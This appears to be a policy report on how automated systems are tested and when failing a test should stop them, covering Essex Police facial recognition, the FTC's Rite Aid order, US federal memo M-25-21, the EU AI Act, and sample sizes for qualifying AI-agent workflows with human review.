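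The Essex Data Ethics Committee, an independent panel that advises public services in the county, told the force not to ignore either result. Data Ethics Committee (2025) suggested that the force bring the two teams together to work out why their results differed. No joint explanation seems to have appeared.

At the time, the Cambridge figure was the better guide to how many wanted people a force's vans would find, because it came from that force's own vans in one of its own towns. The laboratory's method is better for comparing products, versions and thresholds, because every candidate is tested on the same crowd in the same light. A force can use the video to reject a bad version with little effort, but it has to repeat the walk past its own cameras before relying on a new one. Neither result shows how well the Essex operators judge alerts.

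### Bias in finding the right people

Unlike with the national database, the main concern about bias in Essex was unequal rates of correct identification. The Cambridge researchers found that the system was significantly more likely to correctly identify Black participants than others, so a wanted Black person was more likely to be caught than a wanted white person. The researchers suggested lowering the threshold below 55, which would let the system find more of the people it was missing.

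The laboratory found a difference in the same direction. The system identified 94.3 percent of Black men's passes and 86.5 percent of white men's. This difference was not statistically significant in the laboratory's analysis, so Essex Police presents the two studies as disagreeing. But the laboratory tested all six combinations of ethnicity and gender together, which can hide a difference between two of them. The gap between Black and white men is 7.8 percentage points, and the published standard errors imply a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 to 13 points.

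Picking out the widest of many possible gaps exaggerates its importance, although the Cambridge study gave a reason to look at this one. The location could also explain part of the gap, since more Black volunteers took part on the day with the highest identification rate. Both studies seem to show that the system found Black men more easily, but they differ on how certain that finding is.

There is much less evidence on false alerts. At a threshold of 55, the laboratory recorded seven false alerts, from three people, and stated that this was too few to reveal a difference between groups. It still classed the software as equitable at that threshold, because its criteria accept any difference that is not statistically significant. The MASAI trial had to rule out a large increase in missed cancers to count as a success. Under a similar rule, the laboratory would have needed many more false alerts,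 or a much larger sample, to pass the software.

In the Cambridge study, four of the six people whom the system misidentified were Black, compared with a quarter of all participants. If every participant had been equally likely to be misidentified, the chance of four or more of the six being Black would have been about 4 percent. Six cases are too few to establish that the system misidentifies Black people more often, but the disparity is a reason to collect more data.

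### Pause, update and return to 55

Essex Police stopped its deployments after August 26, 2025, once it had seen the Cambridge findings. It received the laboratory's report about three months later, published both studies in March 2026 and resumed deployments in April. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, objected that the force had scanned 2.5 million faces with a system it had not tested. The force commissioned a demanding field test and stopped when the result was bad, which few of the institutions in this report have done, but it did so months after it had begun making arrests.

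Essex Police explained its decision in *Live Facial Recognition*. The force had consulted its supplier, the ethics committee and Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, and had found no disparity between groups in the results of its earlier deployments. It concluded that a threshold of 55 was equitable. The document says the software performed "at a high level" in both studies, but does not mention that in one of them the software found only half of the people on the watchlist. It also says that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification, although the Cambridge researchers had written that the pattern among the six misidentified people was "unlikely to be due to chance alone".

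The force's documents are also inconsistent about what Cambridge recommended. Jennings writes that the Cambridge researchers came to accept a threshold of 55 as equitable after the laboratory's evaluation, but the force's website still includes their suggestion to use a lower one.

Taylor advised against setting the threshold below 50 without an exceptional need. He also advised against going above 55, because the police would miss more offenders. He considered 51 possible, but thought that 1.7 percent more identifications might not justify 0.23 percent more false alerts. The 0.23 figure matches the laboratory's results for a watchlist of 180,000. For an Essex list of about 2,300, the laboratory's scaling rule gives an increase of only 0.003 percentage points, or 3 more false alerts per 100,000 faces.

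By late July 2026, Essex Police had carried out 22 more deployments and scanned 353,000 faces, with 173 alerts, 143 interventions, 57 arrests and no false matches, according to a company announcement in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. Across those faces, a rise of 0.23 percentage points would mean about 800 more false alerts, while the scaled figure would mean about ten. In return, a threshold of 51 might have found another three to six people. Essex could reasonably refuse that trade-off, but the decision is much closer than the advice makes it look. The scaled rates may also be too high for Essex, since they predict about eight false alerts at 55 in these deployments and the force recorded none.

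The vans' record on false alerts since April is good, but it still does not show how many wanted people they miss. Alerts per deployment rose from about five before the pause to about eight after it. The updated software may be finding more people, or the force may have chosen busier places or different watchlists. Repeating the test in which actors walk past the vans would help to separate these explanations, but no repeat appears to have been published.

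A count of false matches can also miss mistakes by officers. For one deployment, Essex Police lists 15 alerts, all correct, and one "incorrect intervention". Officers may have stopped the wrong person after the software made a correct match.

It is also unclear how much the deployments achieve beyond arrests. Big Brother Watch notes that the Cambridge researchers found no noticeable effect on crime. Computer Weekly's *Police facial recognition trials show little evidence of benefits* reports that a comparison of police trials in London, Wales, Berlin and Nice also found no clear evidence of benefit.

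### What regulators and the government now ask for

After auditing Essex and several other forces, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) recommended that all forces routinely test for bias caused by the technology, its training data or the makeup of watchlists. Muncaster (2026), in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*, reports that the ICO again called on forces in August to follow its recommendations.

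On November 4, 2026, the government announced in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) that it intends to legislate for police use of facial recognition and to create an independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. These plans are not yet law, so police chiefs and individual forces still choose their own thresholds. No UK statute specifically requires them to test the software together with the officers who check its matches, the kind of testing a US regulator's order requires of the pharmacy chain Rite Aid.

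## The Rite Aid order: a legal duty to test in conditions of use

From 2012 to 2020, the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face matching to spot customers it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sued the company over this in December 2023 and announced a settlement the same day. The settlement bans face matching in Rite Aid's stores for five years. It also requires the company to test any other biometric surveillance system under the conditions in which staff will use it, and to refuse or withdraw the system unless good evidence shows it is accurate.

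No court decided whether the allegations were true. A federal judge entered the agreed terms in February 2024, and Rite Aid neither admits nor denies the allegations in the FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued on March 5, 2024. In a statement, Rite Aid said that it "fundamentally" disagreed with them. It said the system was a pilot in a limited number of stores, and that it had ended the pilot before the investigation began. Several of the allegations, however, rest on records that Rite Aid employees made.

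### What the FTC alleged

The FTC (2023) alleged that Rite Aid built a watchlist of at least tens of thousands of people and told security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible". If a customer's face matched a watchlist picture with a score above a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen with its vendors, an employee received an alert by phone, usually with both pictures and an instruction. The alert generally did not show the score, so the employee could not tell a borderline match from a strong one. The most common instruction was to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused.

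According to the complaint, Rite Aid never tested the accuracy of this system. It did not ask its first vendor for test results, although the vendor's contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification. It tried the software in a few stores before expanding but did not measure the rate of false alerts there, and it repeated these omissions when it changed vendors. Many of the watchlist photographs were blurred, badly lit or taken from an angle, contrary to the company's standards.

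Employees recorded thousands of false matches between December 2019 and July 2020. One photograph triggered more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 stores from New York to Los Angeles. Another, which staff in the Bronx added in May 2020, triggered more than 1,000 alerts by July, nearly all around Los Angeles. Staff recorded an outcome for fewer than 3 percent of those alerts, and in every case it was "bad match".

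The complaint gives no overall error rate, and no one could have calculated one from the company's records. Staff recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of alerts. The remaining third was not a random sample, since employees who had just confronted someone may have been more or less likely than others to record the outcome.

The FTC also alleged that staff followed customers around stores, searched them and accused them of theft in front of family and coworkers. They searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. In another incident, they called the police and asked a Black woman to leave because an alert matched her to a photograph that employees described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair". If the alert contained both pictures, as most did, staff should have been able to dismiss it at a glance. When the instructions in an alert were only to observe a customer or offer help,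 staff recorded asking the customer to leave more often than observing.

About 60 percent of the stores with face matching were in areas where white people were not the largest group, compared with roughly 20 percent of all Rite Aid stores. The evidence that the software itself made more mistakes there is indirect. Alerts in mainly Black and Asian areas were more likely to have low scores, and low-scoring alerts were more likely to be wrong. The FTC's press release states outright that false matches were more common in those areas, but nobody had measured this.

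### The ban and the testing program

The five-year ban and the testing program apply to different systems. The ban covers face matching for security or surveillance in Rite Aid's stores and on its websites, and no test result could lift it early. The testing program, in Provision III of the order, covers every biometric system the company uses on customers for those purposes, including software that recognizes people by their voice or walk. The program took effect immediately, and the company had 90 days to assess any system already running. Face matching would have come under the program once the ban expired in 2029, and the order lasts until at least 2044.

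Having an employee make the final decision would not exempt a Rite Aid system from the program's testing, because the order covers automated systems "notwithstanding any assistance by a human being". British police cite the same kind of human decision in defense of their face searches.

### Provision III as a test specification

Most of the program's requirements correspond to a failure alleged in the complaint.

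| | Alleged practice | Requirement for a future system |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | No test before or during use | A test before deployment and at least once a year |
| Photographs | Regular use of poor images | Written quality standards and a monthly review of the watchlist |
| Training | One or two hours, rarely verified | Documented training every year, including on automation bias |
| Records | No outcome for two-thirds of alerts | A record of what staff did because of each output |
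| Staff conduct | No response to frequent rule-breaking | A yearly review, and removal of operators who increase the risk to customers |
| Differences between groups | Never checked | Measurement by race, ethnicity, sex, gender, age and disability |

The test must "materially replicate" actual use, taking into account how the company captures images and what its operators do. A vendor's score on clear passport photographs would not meet this requirement if the stores used stills from a ceiling camera. A test without staff would probably not meet it either, because employees choose the watchlist photographs and judge the alerts.

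The company must measure how often the system's outputs are inaccurate and the extent to which it can check them against independent evidence. The order's example of such evidence is a government identity document that confirms who the person is. This check works only if the watchlist includes names, and by July 2020 most entries in Rite Aid's had none. It also provides little information about alerts that staff dismiss, because nobody asks those customers for identification. Testing with volunteers avoids both problems because the testers know who each volunteer is.

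The order requires both parts of a workflow test but does not require the company to combine them. The test has to produce an error rate for the system's outputs, while the log and the yearly review cover what staff did. The company could use the same records to calculate how often staff confront an innocent person, which is the figure that matters most to a customer, but it does not have to.

Another weakness is the duty to measure "statistically significant" differences between groups. As in the laboratory test of the Essex software, a company that collected too little data could truthfully report that it had found no such differences.

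The order also defines operators by their job duties, so a review limited to operators could miss employees who use the system without authorization. The FTC alleged that some Rite Aid employees did this.

Nobody outside the company has to run or check these tests. In *FTC’s Strong Rite Aid Enforcement Order Is a Warning to Companies* (2024), the campaign group EPIC praises the order for requiring independent assessments, but those assessments cover only information security. Bedoya, one of the three commissioners who approved the settlement, called the order a "baseline" in *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya* (2023). He wrote that companies that break the law with such systems in the future should be ready to accept an independent assessor.

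### When the company must refuse or stop

Provision III.G gives two grounds on which Rite Aid must not deploy a system or must stop using it. The first is a lack of "competent and reliable scientific evidence" that the system's outputs are likely to be accurate. This puts the burden of proof on the company. If it has no tests, or only poor ones, it cannot use the system, even if nobody has shown that the system makes mistakes. The company must also consider all the relevant and reliable evidence, so it cannot rely on a good benchmark score and ignore a bad result in its own stores.

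The second ground applies when the company has reason to believe that inaccurate outputs risk causing substantial harm, such as injury, discrimination or severe emotional distress, and changes to the program do not substantially remove that risk in good time. Under this ground, the company may keep running the program unless there is evidence of a problem. Customer complaints count as evidence, and the order requires the company to investigate each one and assess both the output and the staff's response.

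A system might satisfy the first requirement and still have to stop. Suppose 10,000 people visit a group of stores, and 10 of them are on the watchlist. The system correctly flags eight of the 10 and wrongly flags four other visitors, so two-thirds of its alerts are right. Each alert is "likely to be accurate" in the ordinary sense. But if staff act on half of the false alerts, a chain with 200,000 visitors a day would, at these rates, wrongly confront 40 people a day. That is hard to reconcile with the second ground unless staff only offer help.

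The first requirement is also unclear, because the order does not specify which outputs to count. Suppose the system wrongly flags 20 visitors instead of four. If only alerts count, 20 of the 28, or 71 percent, are wrong. But the order's definition of an inaccurate output includes false negatives, which suggests that leaving someone unflagged also counts as an output. If every decision counts, the system made only 22 mistakes in 10,000 and was 99.8 percent accurate. In its complaint, the FTC faulted Rite Aid for having no reasonable basis to believe that "any given match alert was likely to be accurate", which supports counting only alerts, but a company that wanted to keep its system could still argue for counting every decision.

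The second ground also has a gap because it covers only harm from inaccurate outputs. If the software correctly recognizes someone whom staff had no good reason to put on the watchlist, the resulting harm does not trigger the duty to stop. The company must instead address these cases through its rules for adding people to the watchlist and its review of staff conduct.

### Why there is no number, and whether there should be

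The order sets no numerical threshold for deployment, such as a maximum share of wrong alerts or a maximum difference between groups. But at its monthly review, the company must identify any photograph linked to two or more inaccurate outputs and remove it as soon as practicable. That rule would have required the company to remove the Bronx photograph after the first review. A monthly check could still come too late for a photograph that triggers 900 alerts in five days.

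There are good reasons not to set one error limit for a whole system. The order covers many technologies for 20 years, and a limit that was strict in 2024 could be far too loose by 2040. The harm from a false alert also depends on what staff do next, so an error rate that is tolerable when they offer a customer help may be unacceptable when they call the police. A single limit can also become a target, or be as loose as the College of Policing's limit on false alerts. And the FTC had little basis for choosing a limit, because Rite Aid had not recorded how often its alerts were wrong.

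On the other hand, without a numerical threshold the company judges its own results under words like "likely", "substantial" and "timely". Managers who have already paid for a system can interpret a disappointing test generously, and the FTC would have to prove that their interpretation was unreasonable. The order is therefore much easier to enforce against a company that has done no testing, as was allegedly true of Rite Aid, than against one with mediocre results. The FTC can easily establish that no test was done, but litigating the meaning of "likely" could take years. FTC guidance to businesses describes the requirement as "solid proof" that a system is accurate, which is stronger than the order's wording.

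The FTC could have avoided most of this difficulty by requiring the company to set its own numerical limits in writing and file them with the agency before each test. The limits could then have varied with the technology and its use, but the company could not have changed them after seeing the results. The order already requires a written risk assessment before deployment and a yearly report to the board, so this would have added little work.

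### A test plan for a shop

A retailer under these terms would first describe its planned process, including the cameras, the operating threshold, the length of the watchlist and the instructions to staff. It would then set its limits. In the invented example, requiring nine in ten alerts to be correct would allow fewer than one false alert per 10,000 visitors. The retailer might also limit how many innocent customers staff confront, and set a rule that any wrongful call to the police halts the system until the retailer has found the cause.

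The order requires express consent from everyone whose biometric information the company uses in a test. On a plain reading, this rules out a silent trial on ordinary shoppers. A pilot cannot replace the test either, because the company must test before deployment. The company would therefore need volunteers. It would put some of them on a test watchlist, using photographs taken the way its stores take them. All of them would then walk past the actual cameras in several stores, by day and at night, with no other customers present.

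The number of volunteers depends on the limit. If a test produces no false alerts, the true false-alert rate is probably below three divided by the number of passes. In the example, showing that more than half of the alerts would be correct takes about 3,750 passes without a false alert, and showing that nine in ten would be correct takes about 34,000. Repeated passes by the same person provide less information than passes by different people, so the real requirement would be higher.

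Longer watchlists produce more false matches, so a test list ten times as long as the real one would cut the 34,000 passes to about 3,400. The people in the photographs would have to agree to their use. The photographs would also have to be as poor as the store's own, or the result would be too favorable.

The retailer could test its staff separately in open stores. When a volunteer walked in, an employee would receive a prepared alert showing either that volunteer's photograph or a different volunteer's. Observers would record whether the employee dismissed the alert, watched the person or asked them to leave, and would step in before anyone called the police. With 300 wrong alerts spread across many employees, the retailer could estimate the share that staff act on to within about 6 percentage points. Multiplying that share by the number of false alerts per 10,000 visitors would give the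 number of innocent people confronted, which the retailer could compare with its ceiling.

Employees might guess that they were being tested, so the retailer could keep inserting prepared alerts after deployment and check whether its log of actions matched the test results. It would have to repeat the test every year anyway.

### After the order

Rite Aid probably never carried out such a test, and no results from one under Provision III appear to be public. The company was already in bankruptcy when it settled, and it filed again in May 2025. Bacon (2025), in *Rite Aid closes all remaining stores after 63 years in business*, reports that it closed its last 89 stores that October, 19 months into the five-year ban. Retail TouchPoints' *Bankrupt Rite Aid Closes Last of its Brick-and-Mortar Stores* (2025) adds that CVS, Walgreens and other competitors bought pharmacy assets from more than 1,000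 stores. The order binds Rite Aid's "successors and assigns", but that probably does not include a rival that bought only some of its assets.

The FTC's later settlements on related technology have mostly concerned what companies tell their customers. The agency accused IntelliVision, which sells face-matching software, of claiming without adequate evidence that its product had no racial or gender bias. The *Decision and Order*, made final in January 2025, bars the company from making claims about accuracy or bias unless it has "competent and reliable testing" to support them, and requires it to record details of the tests, such as how many people and images it used. The order does not require the company to test in conditions of use, record what operators do, or withdraw a poor product. A seller that makes no claims about accuracy needs no tests under these terms, and Rite Aid's first vendor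 made no such claims in its contract.

According to the FTC, a November 2024 settlement with Evolv, which makes AI weapons scanners, prohibits misleading claims about performance and test results. Biometric Update's *FTC order bars OkCupid from misleading users about biometric data sharing* reports that a proposed 2026 settlement with the dating service concerns misleading statements about how it uses personal data. None of these cases appears to include Provision III's combination of realistic testing, records of staff actions and a duty to stop. This is partly because IntelliVision and Evolv sold their systems to others, while Rite Aid used its system on its own customers.

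## US federal and EU rules: when failing a test means stopping

The FTC's order requires one company to refuse a system it cannot show to be accurate. US federal agencies have had a similar but looser duty since 2024. The current version is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), memorandum M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president. OMB gave agencies 365 days to put safeguards in place for their riskier uses of AI and told them to "safely discontinue" any use that still lacked them. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers to set thresholds before they test, but that part will not apply until December 2027.

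### Which uses count as high-impact

The safeguards apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects, for example, someone's civil rights, health, safety or access to housing. M-25-21 also lists purposes for which it presumes AI is high-impact, including assessing a patient's risk, advising on pretrial release, detecting benefit fraud and identifying criminal suspects. The list covers most of the kinds of system in the earlier sections.

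Under the memorandum, a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", because the definition depends on the basis for a decision, not on who gives final approval. If a benefits officer approves whatever the software recommends, the recommendation is still the basis of the decision.

For each high-impact use, an agency must test before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor the system, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer appeals and collect feedback. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk.

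### What the test has to show

Testing must "reflect expected real-world outcomes". An outcome is what happens to the patient or the applicant, so this seems to require a workflow test. In the impact assessment, the agency must also compare the expected benefit with its existing process.

The detailed requirements are weaker. The agency can support the comparison with "qualitative analysis" instead of measurements. If it has no access to the code, model or data, it may query the system and observe the outputs, or send test cases to the vendor and get the results back. Both are model-only tests, and in the second the vendor tests its own product. These options could apply to many systems. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that contractors had helped develop 72 percent of the deployed uses for which agencies reported an origin.

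M-24-10, the 2024 memorandum that M-25-21 replaced, was stricter about testing. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* notes that the Biden administration's guidance made real-world testing and independent evaluation preconditions for deployment. M-24-10 said that test conditions should match actual use as closely as possible, and that an agency should not use the AI unless the results showed that it would achieve its expected benefits and that the agency had sufficiently reduced the risks.

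Both memoranda tell agencies to stop using AI that lacks the required safeguards, but the testing section of M-25-21 no longer says that a bad result should prevent deployment. Instead, a general passage near the start says that when high-impact AI "is not performing at an appropriate level", the agency must have a plan to discontinue it until it complies with the memorandum. If the agency cannot properly reduce the risk, it must stop using the AI. M-25-21 does not say what level is appropriate or who decides, and neither memorandum sets a numerical threshold.

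### Pilots and waivers

An agency can avoid the safeguards without stopping by calling the use a pilot. Pilots are exempt if they are "of limited scale and duration" and the agency's chief AI officer has certified them, but M-25-21 doesn't put a number on either limit. People must be able to opt out where possible, and the agency must still apply the safeguards "where practicable". M-24-10 had recommended pilots as the final stage of testing, but M-25-21 lets an agency start one without having tested the system at all. Amsterdam's pilot shows the risk, because a flag from the system could lead to a real investigation.

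The chief AI officer can also waive a safeguard for a particular system after finding in writing that the safeguard would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary of it and recertify it every year.

Agencies have rarely used waivers. One of the few appears in the Department of Energy's inventory, according to *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, an article from the federal technology news site FedScoop. The department waived independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, but it had also classed the tool as not high-impact, so the review was not required.

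The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has since given itself a broader waiver power. Its AI directive, revised in September 2026, lets its chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including bans on certain uses. Wilkinson (2026), in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, quotes a critic's objection that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". A waiver must still be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so formally it cannot override M-25-21. Another critic expects that any competent officer could write a justification that explains away the conflict.

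### The "principal basis" exit

Agencies have relied much more on a finding that the AI's output is not a principal basis for any decision. They can make this finding even for a purpose on the presumed list, provided an official documents it for the chief AI officer. Agencies listed 110 such uses in their 2025 inventories, compared with 445 they classed as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

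In 2024, M-24-10 used "principal basis" in its definitions but a broader phrase, AI that could "control or significantly influence" outcomes, in its lists of presumed uses. M-25-21 uses "principal basis" in both places. Under the 2024 wording, an agency with a tool that strongly influenced decisions had to explain why the tool was not covered. Now the presumption arises only if the tool is a principal basis for the decision. Published accounts of the change are each partly right. Brookings contrasts the broader phrase with the new "principal basis", while FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* describes both versions as depending on "a principal basis".

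The change has had a visible but limited effect. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years' inventories. Of those in the old high-risk categories, 175 were still in the new one and 32 had dropped out. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the output was not the principal basis for a decision.

Agencies also apply the test very differently. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) classed two of its nearly 450 uses as high-impact, while Veterans Affairs classed 59 percent of its uses as high-impact. One tool that HHS did not class as high-impact extracts information from reports about the safety of migrant children released from government care. HHS considers the task too narrow to be the basis of a decision. But an employee who reads only the extracted data cannot act on a warning that the tool omits.

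In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) applied similar reasoning to federal hiring. According to *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (Alder, 2026), OPM holds that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the data and the reasoning before adopting the result. OPM added that human oversight alone is not enough, because the official's own review has to justify the decision.

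This argument is reasonable if officials review the evidence independently. The Swedish radiologists often overruled their software, but those in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues often followed it even when it was wrong. An agency could find out which group its staff resemble by hiding the AI's recommendation in a random half of cases, as Dane County did with its risk score, and comparing the decisions. But once an agency decides that a use is not high-impact, M-25-21 no longer requires it to test anything, including the assumption behind that decision.

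Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. Her criterion would cover many more systems, including some that hardly affect the result. An agency could keep the work manageable by first doing a short test of how much the AI influences decisions, then a full test only where it changes many of them.

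Bracken (2026), in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*, reports that the Small Business Administration was piloting a model to detect fraud in pandemic loans. Managers said the model was not high-impact, although it might flag loans as fraudulent. The agency's inspector general disagreed and noted that the pilot was missing from its public inventory. The agency accepted all of the inspector general's recommendations, including one for a better way to identify high-impact uses.

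### The deadline of April 3, 2026

Agencies had a year to comply with M-25-21 and had known of similar requirements since March 2024. Even so, Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

| | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 90 deployed high-impact uses, all with the safeguard questions answered; four others retired or moved back to pre-deployment |
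| Labor | One high-impact use, reported as compliant |
| NASA | One high-impact use, with monitoring unfinished and no completed independent review |
| State | Two high-impact uses with no information about appeals; a third retired after a pilot |
| Environmental Protection Agency | One deployed high-impact use that did not yet meet every requirement; a records system reclassified as not high-impact |
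| Energy | Both deployed high-impact uses reclassified as not high-impact |
| Transportation, Commerce, HHS, Justice, DHS | No updated inventory |

Some of the reclassifications look reasonable. The two at Energy were versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and a general office assistant may not be the main basis for any decision about a person. Veterans Affairs had far more work to do than the other agencies. It had reported 215 high-impact uses in all, according to Government Executive (2026), so well over half were not in full deployment.

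DHS published its update in July, more than three months late. It had over 50 high-impact uses at various stages and had filled in most of the missing information, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). But Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of DHS, had moved a license plate tool back to the pilot stage, although the department said the tool had been operational since September 2025. Customs and Border Protection had downgraded a mobile identity tool for travelers and deleted its answers about safeguards. Neither agency gave a reason. The Transportation Security Administration, by contrast, reclassified a screening tool as high-impact.

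The July update did not satisfy Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), who argued in October in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the administration's minimal standards.

### Has poor performance stopped any system?

FedScoop gives no test result for any of the retired uses it describes. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued any use that "did not meet federal standards", but did not say whether the problem was accuracy or paperwork. NASA also said it had removed uses that did not meet the requirements.

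The most likely case is ICE's "Hurricane Score", which rated people in immigration proceedings from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. ICE had used it since February 2019 and listed it as retired in July 2026. ICE gave no explanation. A Brookings researcher told FedScoop she guessed that "it didn't actually help them", but ICE might equally have retired it because of the deadline, a change in detention policy or a replacement system.

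The public inventories don't show whether agencies retired AI uses because they failed a test. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists every field in the form. An agency with a deployed high-impact use must say whether it has tested the system, but the form has no field for the score, the limit or the reason for retiring a use. More than 300 of the roughly 3,600 uses in the 2025 inventories, about 9 percent, were retired, and some of them may well have failed a test.

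A system could also fail its test and remain in use. Suppose an agency tests a fraud model and finds that only 11 percent of its flags are correct. The agency records the result, completes the impact assessment, trains its staff and sets up an appeals process. It has now carried out every required practice. The only remaining obstacle to using the model is the sentence about "an appropriate level", and the agency itself decides whether 11 percent is appropriate. This protects wrongly flagged applicants much less than Amsterdam's condition, which was unworkable as worded but did concern the results.

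### The EU's thresholds

The EU's AI Act has its own list of high-risk uses, which also includes public benefits decisions, hiring and biometric identification. Article 9, in the text adopted in 2024, requires the *provider*, usually the developer, to test a high-risk system before selling it or putting it into service. The provider must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. For example, the metric might be the share of innocent applicants the system flags, and the threshold 5 percent.

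The Act does not define a "probabilistic threshold". Under a strict reading, the provider would have to show with stated confidence that the error rate is below the limit, as the Swedish screening trial did with its 20 percent margin. Under a loose reading, an average score on stored data would be enough. For example, if a system wrongly flags 8 of 200 innocent applicants, its measured error rate is 4 percent, which passes a 5 percent limit under the loose reading. It fails under the strict reading because the 95 percent confidence interval extends to nearly 8 percent.

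The Act indirectly bars a system that misses its threshold from the market. Article 9 does not say this outright, but the provider may not sell a system that breaks the Act's requirements, and any remaining risk must be acceptable. However, Article 9 does not prevent a provider from loosening the threshold after a failure and testing again. The provider must keep dated and signed test reports, so an inspector could discover the change. But for most stand-alone systems, the provider assesses its own compliance, and no outside body checks the reports before the system goes on sale.

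Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy", much the same phrase as in M-25-21, but it also requires the provider to declare the level and the metrics in the instructions for use, so a buyer can hold the vendor to the declared figures. Rite Aid's first vendor, which disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification, could not have met this requirement.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people who use it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. It does not require the provider to measure whether those people catch mistakes, so a provider could test only the model and comply by adding a clear warning and a stop button.

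The article has a stricter rule for identifying people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each would accept 30 percent of wrong matches, and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 9 percent. If both mistake the same lookalikes for the right person, the figure could stay close to 30 percent, so the benefit of a second checker also needs testing. National or EU law can exempt police and border authorities from the rule as disproportionate.

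The Act has its own version of the "principal basis" exemption. Under Article 6, a system on the high-risk list is exempt from the requirements if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence decisions. But this exemption does not cover any system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate them automatically. A model like Smart Check, which scored individual applicants, would almost certainly count as profiling.

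None of these articles applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, an EU Council statement. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that amendments delaying them came into force six days earlier. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products.

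### Who sets the number, who sees it and what follows

| | M-25-21 | EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limit | The agency, if it chooses to set one | The provider, before testing |
| Who sees it | No duty to publish or report it | Regulators on request; buyers see the declared accuracy |
| What follows from poor performance | A plan to suspend use, and an end to it if the agency cannot reduce the risk | Correction, withdrawal or recall if the system breaks the Act's requirements |

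Neither set of rules gives the decision to someone independent. Under M-25-21, the agency that wants the system decides what performance is good enough. Under the AI Act, the company that wants to sell the system decides, or the public body does if it builds its own, as Amsterdam did. An agency knows its own caseload and staff, but a company has to choose one threshold for many buyers, and the share of correct flags can vary widely between them, as it did between hospitals using the second Epic sepsis model. A buyer in the EU would therefore still need to set its own limit and test the system with its own staff, though Article 9 does not require buyers to do so.

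The EU's figures will be easier for outsiders to find. The Act puts instructions for use, including the declared accuracy, in a public database, except for systems used in areas such as policing and migration, where people have little choice about whether the system is used on them. The database will show the accuracy the provider claims, but not necessarily the threshold the provider set before the test.

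The EU also sets heavier penalties. A provider that breaks its obligations faces fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, although each country decides to what extent it fines its own public bodies. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to a national regulator. M-25-21 names no penalty and says it creates no rights for the public, so a person harmed by a system that should have been stopped cannot use the memorandum to force an agency to stop it.

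## AI agents with human review: qualifying a workflow statistically

Under a strict reading of the EU's Article 9, a developer would have to show, at a stated confidence level, that a system's error rate is below a limit. Three papers from autumn 2026 give methods for doing this, or something close to it, when an AI agent (software that carries out multi-step tasks) shares its work with people. For example, a company might let an agent answer questions about financial reports, release the answers that look safe and send the rest to an analyst. The company needs to know whether the agent and analyst together stay within its error limit, and how much of the analyst's time that takes.

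### How many cases support a limit

Suppose a workflow handles n independent test cases without an error. If its true error rate is p, the chance of getting one case right is 1 − p, and the chance of getting all n right is (1 − p)^n. To support a limit of 5 percent at 95 percent confidence, the tester needs enough cases that a workflow with a 5 percent error rate would have at most a 5 percent chance of a clean result:

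0.95^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4.

At 95 percent confidence, 59 clean cases support an error rate below 5 percent, and 149 support a rate below 2 percent. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the same formula to software that learns by trial and error, and finds that about 45 clean runs are enough for a 5 percent limit at 90 percent confidence.

One error in 59 cases raises the upper limit on the error rate that the data support to about 7.8 percent. A tester who wants to allow one error and still support a limit of 5 percent needs 93 cases.

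| Errors allowed | Cases for a 5% limit | Cases for a 2% limit | Chance that a workflow with a 1% error rate passes the 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 149 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 236 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 313 | 87% |

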